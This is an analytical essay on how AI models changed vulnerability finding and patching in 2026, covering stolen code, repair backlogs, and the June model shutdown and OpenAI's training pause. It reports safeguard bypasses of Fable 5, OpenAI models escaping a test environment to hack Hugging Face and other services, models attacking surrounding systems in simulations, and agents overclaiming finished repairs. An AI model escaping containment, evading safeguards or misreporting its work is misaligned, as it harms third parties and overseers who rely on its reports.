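AI models can now do much of that reading. Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (August 2026) describes a system that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, uses to examine code. In a recent investigation, Mandiant used it to look for flaws in a company's stolen code before the thieves could find them. The system found over 100 critical flaws in two days.

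It first works out what the program is for and which parts an outsider can reach, and a consultant checks the result. A small, cheap model then goes through every relevant file to find the places where outside data enters. For each place, other agents gather the related code from the rest of the program and check whether someone could get in without permission or whether harmful data could reach a sensitive operation. Several more agents try to confirm or refute each suspected flaw. Finally, consultants try to reproduce each attack themselves and discard any that don't work.

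Google sells security services based on tools like this, so it has an incentive to publicise good results. Google doesn't name the company or say how much code the company had, so it is hard to judge how impressive 100 flaws in two days is. The code may also have been unusually poor. But Mandiant has used the system for ten months on tens of millions of lines of code, and the findings have led to 12 published CVE entries for flaws in web extensions and open-source projects.

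A thief could build something similar and would need only part of it, because a thief can stop at the first flaw that works, while Mandiant has to confirm and report every serious one. Mandiant (2026) reported in September that several attacker groups were already using AI to look for flaws. In May, Google disclosed the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal planning mass attacks with a zero-day exploit that an AI model had helped develop.

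Stealing code has also become easier to automate. In one case from the September report, an attacker took over an AI coding assistant on a developer's computer at a company that provides software as an online service. A worm then spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories and copied the source code. Companies of this kind lose the most from code theft, because the attacker can search the stolen code with no risk of being noticed.

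### Why a stolen secret can't be taken back

F5 could remove the hackers from its network, but they would still have its source code. A leaked MAPP alert or a copied government register can't be taken back either. The owner still has the information, so nothing appears to be missing, but it no longer has an advantage over the thief.

Having a copy of BIG-IP's code doesn't give someone the power to change the official version, so they can't repair everyone else's systems or publish an update under F5's name. Hackers who got into the build system might have inserted malicious code, which is why F5 paid outsiders to check for it. But F5 could have reversed even that by removing the code, rebuilding the product from a clean copy and issuing an update.

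Vendors can make stolen secrets less useful by changing their code. Once a customer installs the fix for a flaw, stolen notes about it are useless against that customer. Stolen source code also becomes outdated as the vendor rewrites the product, and hackers who have lost access can't read new code before its release. Most of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds come from recent changes, so an old copy may lack many of the flaws in the current version. But flaws in old code can last for years, as the 2010 mistake in FFmpeg shows.

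None of this would have required a new model. A vendor whose code is stolen can assume that the thief will search it with the best models available, and can use the same models to search it first. The vendor also has the engineers who wrote the code, and it can fix what it finds. But it has to find every flaw the thief might find, and then persuade customers to install the fixes.

### What a training halt would change after a theft

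A training halt wouldn't prevent thefts or leaks. The F5 hackers may have got in during 2023, when AI models were little help with such work, and Hangzhou DPTech's leak happened more than a decade earlier. A halt also wouldn't stop thieves from using AI to read what they steal, since existing models already do this well.

A halt to new AI models would stop stolen code from becoming more valuable with each release. Whoever has the BIG-IP code from 2025 can search it again whenever a stronger model comes out, and the repeated searches of Firefox show how many flaws a stronger model can still find in code that has already been searched. During a halt, thieves could still improve their tools and run existing models for longer, but F5 could do the same. As F5 fixed the flaws found by its own searches, the stolen copy would gradually become less useful.

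If training continued instead, F5 might get a stronger model before the thieves did, as selected defenders did with Mythos Preview. A halt would remove that opportunity, which matters after a theft because the vendor no longer has better access to the code than the thieves. The head start only helps if customers install the fixes before attackers get a comparable model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and attackers were still finding BIG-IP systems without the October 2025 fixes more than five months after F5 released them. Some attackers wouldn't have to wait for an open-weight model. Mandiant has seen attackers use shared accounts and automated sign-ups to get around the safeguards on commercial models.

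## The 2026 repair backlog: when finding flaws is no longer the hard part

After the theft, F5 could still change its product for every customer, which the hackers couldn't do. During 2026, repair became the main constraint on security because AI models were finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. If defenders already know about more flaws than they can fix, a better model for finding flaws may not help them much, and a training halt would set them back less than the earlier searches of Firefox suggest.

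### How many of the findings have been fixed

Anthropic wrote in April that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May progress report on the programme that gives selected defenders the model, counted more than 10,000 high-severity and critical flaws. About 50 partners had found most of them in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

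Outsiders can't check the partners' totals or see how many of those flaws the partners have fixed. They know more about the open-source projects that Anthropic searched itself. The May figures below come from The Decoder, and the November figures come from a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
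| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the official code | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 0.4% of the suspected flaws by May and 1.7% by November. These percentages understate their speed because they include flaws that nobody had reported to them. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported, maintainers had fixed 6% by May and 12% by November. Some of the unfixed ones may not be real, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without an independent check, often at the maintainers' request.

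Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number in May. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, some had probably released fixes without announcing them, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much. Every report sent by 22 May was more than 90 days old by late August. Even if all 629 fixes were for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still be open. The true share could be lower because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, Anthropic may have missed some fixes and later removed duplicate reports from its totals.

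The backlog of reported flaws without a known fix also grew, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates Anthropic added about 21 reports a day, while maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. They had answered 71% of the reports by November, down from 91% in May, although some of the November reports were only days old.

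Anthropic is also a bottleneck. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic has reported only 1,862 of them, mainly because it lacks the capacity to report more. VulnCheck, a company that tracks flaws and attacks, found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Those fixes are good for the projects' users, but they mean other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

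Schneier on Security called it "weird" that almost nothing had been patched by May and suspected "something fishy" in the data. Anthropic now addresses part of this complaint by publishing a hash for each finding on the dashboard. The hash is a code computed from the full report, and it would change if anyone altered the text. Once the details are public, anyone can check that Anthropic wrote them before the hash appeared. The hash doesn't prove that the flaw is serious, or even real. Confirmed fixes and public advisories are better evidence of that, but there are still only a few hundred of them.

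### What the Linux numbers count

Linux developers have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reports that a typical kernel release used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. That number passed 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and 1,500 with Linux 7.2. The 2,000 in the title is a projection for Linux 7.3 that assumes the trend continues.

These are flaws that developers have fixed, so the rising total shows how much repair work they are doing, not how much remains. It is also a poor guide to how dangerous each flaw is. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed all 481 kernel flaws published in the first three and a half weeks of July and concluded that, in general, none needed an emergency patch. A few were urgent for particular users, such as companies that run strangers' virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

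Someone still has to sort 20 flaws a day to find the few that matter. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches his team handled in one cycle (216 to 324) were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI.

AI-written patches can therefore add to the backlog even when they are correct. A maintainer has to read each one, decide whether it belongs in the kernel and check that it doesn't break anything.

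### OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an AI system that searches the kernel, tests the flaws it finds and drafts repairs. Each of the 948 flaws the paper listed would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) explains how the system worked. "Scout" agents picked out promising parts of the code, and other agents read these closely for flaws. A third group tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine. A fourth group wrote exploits and candidate patches. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) adds that a person checked every exploit and patch.

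The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026) gives figures for this run and for an earlier one with a similar system:

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | A newer security model |
| Flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | About $514,000 | $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | About $3,100 | About $1,280 |

The October run found nearly six times as many flaws for about 2.4 times the money, and it covered only 7% of the kernel's code. The scouts had chosen the code that looked most likely to contain flaws, so multiplying 948 by 14 would not give a sensible estimate for the whole kernel.

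OpenAI had a draft patch for each of these flaws, but kernel developers had accepted fixes for only 61, or 6%. They were preparing fixes for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. These numbers include fixes by people unconnected to OpenAI. The other 545 flaws had no sign of a fix in progress. OpenAI had sent maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious flaws, and was still checking the rest. News headlines, such as *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), nevertheless described the flaws as "found and patched".

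The 299 flaws under discussion are the most exposed because attackers can read the discussion too. Dirty Frag showed that a public fix alone may give attackers enough information to exploit a flaw.

### Why control over the code matters most for repair

Attackers can often match defenders at finding flaws. They may even be able to write a good patch, but they can't put it into the next version of Windows. Only the people who control the official code and its release can fix a flaw for everyone.

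Properly fixing a flaw also stops every exploit for it from working on updated machines, including exploits held by attackers the vendor has never heard of. Even a stronger AI model won't help an attacker exploit that flaw on those machines. Finding the flaw without fixing it doesn't stop an attacker who already knows about it.

Companies have patched their own code faster than volunteers have patched open-source code. Anthropic released Claude Security in the spring, and within three weeks its customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic found by about the same date. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

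OpenAI published even larger totals for its tool, Codex Security. According to TestingCatalog, people had marked more than 70,000 of its findings as fixed by June, and software had automatically classed another 500,000 as fixed. Neither company says how many of these flaws were serious, and the automatic count may include flaws in code that someone deleted or rewrote for other reasons. But the customers did this work with models that were already widely available. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 without waiting for the stronger safeguards it wanted for models like Mythos Preview.

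Even when an AI model helps find a flaw, repairing it can take months of work by people in several organisations. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to fix two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites that had not yet updated.

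### Fixes that users haven't installed

A fix in the official code protects users only once it reaches their machines. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. So unless Anthropic missed some fixes, at most 629 of the reported flaws are fixed on every user's machine.

The delay has several parts, and recent cases show how long each can last:

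| Step | Recent example |
|---|---|
| Maintainers write a fix | Two weeks on average for a serious Mythos Preview finding, as of May 2026 |
| Distributors ship the fix | More than 28 days for Copy Fail, whose fix looked routine |
| Customers install it | Attackers were still exploiting a BIG-IP flaw more than five months after F5 fixed it |

The two-week average covers only flaws that maintainers had fixed by May, so it leaves out the ones that take longer to fix. The other two examples are single cases and may be worse than usual.

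Suppose that every two weeks, half of the machines that still lack an update install it. The average machine then waits 14/ln 2, or about 20 days, after the fix comes out. If writing the fix takes 14 days, the average machine is vulnerable for about 34 days after someone reports the flaw. A model that writes the fix in one day would reduce this to about 21 days.

But the 20 days after the release would stay the same, and they are often the more dangerous period because attackers can use the fix to build an exploit. Even without a better AI model, vendors can shorten this period by installing updates automatically, and customers can shorten it by testing updates faster.

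Poor repairs make customers slower to install updates. After Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, the kernel team published several new versions within days, partly to correct incomplete fixes. In Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News*, Artem Tashkinov complains that this causes "massive administrative fatigue" for maintainers and those who ship the kernel to users. A company that has to test and install three updates in a week may well decide to wait for the next one.

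Customers who can't update quickly, such as a hospital, can still make attacks harder by turning off the parts of the kernel they don't need. OpenAI also tried its exploits on the restricted version of Linux that Google uses for a hacking competition, which exposes less of the kernel to attackers. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the exploits for taking control worked there.

### Are models better at attack or repair?

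Repair might become much faster if models could write patches that people could trust. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues tested how well existing models do this. They gave AI agents the same flaws to attack and to repair.

Part of the test used five environments, each with a program, a working setup and a set of tests. The researchers kept these private so that agents couldn't find the answers online or reproduce them from training data. Some of the flaws were real ones that vendors had not yet patched, and one environment was a modified protocol built for the study.

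Seven combinations of a model and its supporting software had three hours for each task. An attacker had to submit an exploit, and a defender had to submit a repair that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Ordinary programs graded the work from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
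| C | 0.19 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scored higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for a repair. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had the highest average repair score, 0.32, compared with 0.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.22 for Anthropic's Opus 5. GLM-5.3 was also nearly as good as Opus 5 at attacking.

Heldt and colleagues also used 209 memory errors that were already public. Here an attack succeeded if it triggered the error, for example by crashing the program, even without taking control of anything. A repair succeeded if the patched program compiled and the error no longer appeared.

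| Model | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

The type of flaw made a large difference. Opus 4.7 triggered all 20 errors in which a program used memory it had already released, but repaired only 11. An agent can trigger such an error by finding one sequence of steps that causes it, but to repair it, the agent has to understand which part of the program should own the memory and for how long.

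### Repairs that only seem to work

A repair can stop the original exploit and still leave the flaw open to another one. Heldt and colleagues examined 524 versions of the defenders' patches that stopped the original exploit. Against 92 of these versions (18%), at least one other exploit the researchers tried still succeeded. Some versions were intermediate, and the agent might have improved them later, so the share for finished patches could be lower. It could also be higher, since nobody can test every possible exploit.

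They also ran contests in which an attacking agent could read the defender's patch before responding. Defenders changed the code in 117 rounds and won only two of them. Some of the losses may not have involved a successful attack, because an attacker also won if the patch broke the program, and the results don't show how often that happened. The rounds were also parts of longer contests, so one weak defence could lose several in a row.

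Agents were poor judges of their own repairs. A random sample of the records included 12 repairs in the private environments that had a known score and that the agent had claimed were complete. Nine of the 12 received less than full marks, so someone has to check such a patch before a maintainer can safely accept it.

When the researchers told agents where in the source code to look, repair scores rose by 0.11 in environments A and B and by 0.19 in D1, but stayed the same in the other two. In a separate experiment with GPT-6 Sol, the same kind of hint improved one repair out of nine and made no difference to the rest.

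Vendors can often give a model such hints, for instance from a GWP-ASan crash report, and the engineers who wrote the code may know where to look without one. Crash telemetry can therefore help existing models repair flaws as well as find them, though the study suggests the gain is modest.

### What the scores can't show

Environment D1 scores attacks and repairs on different things, so its results don't show that models are seven times better at attack than at repair. A repair has to pass security tests and keep the program working, while one good exploit may be enough for an attacker. Nobody has worked out how much attacking skill is worth a given amount of repairing skill. The two scores could be far apart even if the model were equally useful to both sides.

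The study also can't show whether repair is harder for flaws in general. Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent other software. In two further sets of cryptographic tasks, repair scored higher than attack. The results for public and private flaws can't be compared directly, because the tasks, models and scoring differed.

The agents worked alone, whereas in practice maintainers can correct or reject a patch. A model that writes a flawed repair in ten minutes might still save an engineer a day, or waste a day if the mistake is hard to see.

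Comparing two models on the same task avoids most of these problems, because both have to meet the same standard. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 ran in the same supporting software on the same 209 flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex failed at 48 attacks and 34 repairs. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs, which reduced failed attacks by 83% and failed repairs by 9%.

This result comes from only one pair of models. The flaws were public, so either model could have seen some of the official fixes in training. A newer generation might also improve differently. But if the result is typical, new training has helped attackers more than it has helped people who write patches.

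### What a halt would cost if repair is the bottleneck

While a backlog exists, a better way of finding flaws mostly lengthens it. If maintainers receive 21 reports a day and can fix three, they will still fix only three when a new model doubles the reports to 42. Attackers don't have this problem, because an unfixed flaw is as useful to them whether or not anyone has reported it.

Maintainers would not run out of work during a halt, because Anthropic alone has nearly 33,000 suspected flaws that it hasn't reported. Existing models would find more, but a halt would give maintainers time to catch up before a stronger model exposed another set. With enough extra staff and money to fix 16 flaws a day instead of three, they could clear Anthropic's 4,458 open reports in about nine months.

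This argument is weaker for well-staffed vendors. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in one month, so it can use a model that finds more. A better model could also help overwhelmed maintainers by picking out the worst flaws for them to fix first. And it could check new code before release without adding to the backlog of old flaws. A halt would prevent future improvements in all of these uses.

The greater harm from halting new AI models would be the loss of better repairs. AI companies are already trying to provide them. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced tools meant to go beyond finding flaws and speed up the whole patching process. If future models could write patches that maintainers rarely had to correct, a halt could leave millions of machines exposed for longer.

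How much time automated patch writing would save depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a fix takes ten hours, with four spent writing the patch and six spent checking it, adapting it to older versions and releasing it. If a model wrote perfect patches instantly but people still did the other six hours of work, they could fix only about 1.7 times as many flaws. If the patches were reliable enough to cut those six hours to one, the same people could fix ten times as many flaws as before.

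Existing models write patches quickly, but their record doesn't yet justify much trust. Better tests, more attempts and hints from people who know the code can still improve their patches without new training. On current evidence, a halt to training would do overworked open-source maintainers little harm in the first year or two, but more later if training was about to produce repairs they could rely on. Kernel developers could help show how close models are to producing such repairs by recording how many of OpenAI's 948 draft patches they accept unchanged and how many later need another fix.

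## Two interruptions to frontier AI in 2026 and what defenders lost

Nobody has stopped all training of frontier models, so estimates of what defenders would lose have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the repair backlog. Two interruptions in the summer of 2026 provide more direct evidence. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for two weeks or more. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its next models. Only OpenAI's pause resembles a training halt, because Anthropic's customers lost models they already had.

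### How the June shutdown happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and used classifiers, smaller AI systems, to block requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders.

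Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary. The next evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national. The department counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

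On 26 June, Commerce let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 stayed barred for everyone else, and Fable 5 stayed barred too, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Fable 5 was slightly less useful to defenders when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

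### Which defenders lost access

| Group | After 12 June |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | Lost it until 1 July, but could still use Opus 4.8 |
| Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 | Lost it until at least 26 June |
| Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company | Kept Mythos Preview |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Lost either its access to Mythos or its invitation |
| Teams at the US National Security Agency (NSA) that stage test attacks | Reportedly lost Mythos, but it is unclear which version |

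Reports differ on whether Glasswing members also lost access to Mythos Preview, the older model from April. The wording of Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) implies that they did. But The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* cites a Bloomberg report that some members still had it, and Cisco and Dragos confirmed this. Bloomberg's report is also consistent with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company promised that access to all its other models would not change.

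The number of members that kept the preview is unknown. About 50 organisations had used it since April, and Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members had to meet certain conditions before they could use it, so many may not have started by 12 June.

heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists ENISA among the members that lost access. The Next Web gives a more detailed account, in which ENISA had only received an invitation, which Anthropic then withdrew. The NSA's case is harder to explain. Defense One (2026) relays an official's account that the agency's teams lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Glasswing, but Cisco and Dragos were in the same programme and kept the preview. Perhaps the NSA teams were using Mythos 5. The agency had itself been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according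 to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

Most defenders therefore lost whatever advantage a three-day-old model had over the next best one they could get. The next best model was Mythos Preview for Cisco, and Opus 4.8 or a rival such as GPT-5.5 for a company outside Glasswing. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 wasn't an easy replacement, because the government asked OpenAI in late June to release it only as a limited preview.

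### Why the government acted

In the letter ordering the shutdown, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials were also uneasy about who was already using Mythos. They had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

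An official gave another reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. The reasoning is similar to that behind an embargo, except that the order took Mythos 5 away from defenders as well.

The bypass itself seems to have been minor. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the government had tested other models against the same standard, and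 asked for the factual basis of the military intelligence finding.

The government would have reason to worry even without that bypass. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners.

### The security professionals' open letter

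Two days after the order, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, asked the government to reverse it. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred people had signed, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Google.

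Their best argument is that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. According to Stamos, the skill that alarmed the White House was writing a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. Security teams need such code to understand what they are protecting against, and attackers can get it from GPT-5.5 or Kimi. The order therefore took almost nothing from attackers. But vetted defenders lost Mythos 5, which could show them which flaws were most urgent by turning a proof of concept into a complete automated attack.

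Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg that companies have a limited period to strengthen their systems before attackers learn to use frontier AI fully, and that the order shortened that period. Many security teams also include foreign nationals, so even a company allowed to keep using a model might have had to exclude some of its experts.

The argument is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. If other models can do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, defenders can use those models too. The signatories wrote that Fable 5's strict safeguards became a joke among security professionals the day it came out. Stamos added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. Defenders outside Glasswing probably hadn't expected it to help much with such work.

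A training halt that bound every developer wouldn't be one-sided in this way, because attackers wouldn't get new models either. It would also give defenders more of the time Gloster wants for them. If a halt bound only American companies, the signatories' objection would fully apply, because attackers could use newer Chinese models.

### Are attackers short of zero-days?

Saxe opposed the shutdown for a different reason. He thinks defenders were losing long before modern AI, because the people his employers hired to test their defences broke in alarmingly often. He infers that attackers were not short of zero-days or other ways in. If they had been, AI's new ability to find flaws should have caused a surge in break-ins, and he sees no sign of one. He concludes that stronger models add little for attackers but could finally give defenders the advantage, perhaps by letting a hundred AI agents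 work alongside each security engineer.

But if extra flaws are worth little to attackers, finding and fixing a few of them may be worth little to defenders. Suppose a company has *m* independent weaknesses, such as unpatched flaws and stolen passwords, and an attacker who tries them all has a 20% chance of success with each. The chance of getting in is

P = 1 − 0.8ᵐ

| Number of weaknesses | Chance that the attacker gets in |
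|---|---|
| 40 | 99.99% |
| 20 | 98.8% |
| 15 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 20% |

If the company starts with 20 weaknesses, an AI model that finds 20 more for the attacker makes almost no difference, as Saxe argues. But a model that helps the company remove five also makes little difference, because the company has to remove about 15 before it is noticeably safer. Some of those 15 will be passwords or settings that nobody would find by searching source code.

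Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* cites Verizon data on attacks against companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those attacks exploited a software vulnerability, so even perfect software would not have prevented the other three quarters.

Saxe's conclusion can still hold despite this objection because he hopes AI agents will do more than find flaws. He wants them to find bad settings, help people repair them and eventually make the repairs alone. He also says that frontier models are only part of what is needed, and that much of the hard work is building reliable systems around them. Developers could continue that work with existing models during a halt, though they might need better models before they could trust agents to make repairs unsupervised.

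Attackers often need zero-days to break into well-protected products such as an up-to-date phone or browser. In the table, removing one of two weaknesses cuts the attacker's chance of success from 36% to 20%. Finding flaws is therefore worth more to Apple or Mozilla than to a typical small company, at least within that company's own network.

The lack of a surge is also weak evidence that attackers have all the zero-days they need. Until June, Anthropic gave its strongest hacking models only to selected defenders, and that policy might have prevented a surge. Saxe acknowledges that many break-ins go unnoticed, but argues that a large increase would still have been visible.

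### Defending a company without the newest models

Some security experts told companies not to worry about losing Mythos 5. BankInfoSecurity's *Mythos Shutdown Contains a Message* (2026) includes advice to operators of industrial equipment that they don't need Mythos at all. Phil Venables, former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that a company without Mythos could run an older model on its own code and would still find an alarming number of flaws.

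Axios also reports that AISLE, a cheaper system that combines its own models with open ones, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used library for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. These counts are weak evidence of which system is better at finding flaws, because Axios doesn't report how long each searched or whether one had searched before the other began.

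For companies that mostly run other people's software, Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC recommends basics such as limiting who can reach which data and keeping up with known flaws. A hospital can do this without any AI model, but it can manage without Mythos Preview partly because some of its suppliers have used it. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that companies such as Mozilla may have needed only a few weeks with the model before attackers had anything similar. The advice that most companies don't need the model is therefore good for hospitals during a halt, but it doesn't settle what browser makers would lose.

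### OpenAI's pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped its frontier models from doing research that involved running code or using tools with internet access, and gradually allowed this research again under tighter controls.

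OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from how well it did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the incident but might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill on OpenAI's own scale.

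OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to expand its monitoring of models during training. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller ones continued.

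OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large training run restarted on 28 August and that four days later OpenAI announced Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. During one test on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra found two unknown ones and used them in its attack. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced security skills first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, so most defenders still had to wait for them after training resumed.

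Defenders could keep using the models they already had. Gonzales (2026) notes in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that Daybreak Blue already gave approved security professionals access to GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws and check patches.

The case against a halt leaves out the harm that testing new models can do. In the Hugging Face incident, five services had to deal with a break-in because a company was testing its own models. A halt would mean fewer new models to test, though tests of existing ones could still go wrong. But newer models may be less likely to break into other systems. OpenAI simulated the incident, giving models the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. If OpenAI had stopped training before Astra, it would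 have been left with the model more prone to attack.

### Losing a model and waiting for one

| | June shutdown | OpenAI's pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Use of two released models | Some training of unreleased models |
| What defenders lost | Their newest model | Nothing they already had |
| What attackers lost | Fable 5 with its safeguards | Nothing they already had |
| Which developer had to stop | Anthropic | OpenAI |
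| How long it lasted | 14 to 19 days | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |

A training halt would leave Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in use, so complaints about the June shutdown aren't evidence of what a halt would do. A security team that loses a model in the middle of a search has to switch tools and perhaps start again, while a team waiting for a better model can carry on.

OpenAI's pause left existing models alone, as a halt would, but it was far smaller. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might have required such a pause. Defenders and attackers could therefore still expect stronger models from other companies.

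### No measured effect on defenders

Neither company, in its account of its interruption, gives figures for the effect on the number of flaws found, fixes shipped or attacks. The people who warned in June that defenders would be harmed did so within days of the order, before anyone could have measured the harm.

Even a careful count of fixes might not have shown a shutdown's effect. At their average rate between May and November, maintainers would fix about 58 of the flaws Anthropic had reported every 18 days. If fixes arrived at random, that total would typically vary by about eight in either direction, so a shutdown that prevented ten fixes would be hard to distinguish from chance. Maintainers also had enough of a backlog to keep fixing flaws at full speed without new reports.

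Anthropic could get a better answer from its Glasswing partners. Some partners got Mythos 5 back soon after 26 June and others waited longer, while some had Mythos Preview throughout. If Anthropic published how many confirmed flaws each group found per week from April to August, outsiders could see whether findings fell when a group lost a model and recovered when it came back. The groups would differ in other ways, since the government chose which organisations to approve, but comparing each group with its own earlier record would partly correct for this.

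A result like that would still cover only a few weeks. In June, security teams expected to get the models back, so they could postpone a difficult search. If a halt lasted years, they would have a reason to build better systems around existing models, as the Illinois researchers did for Windows.

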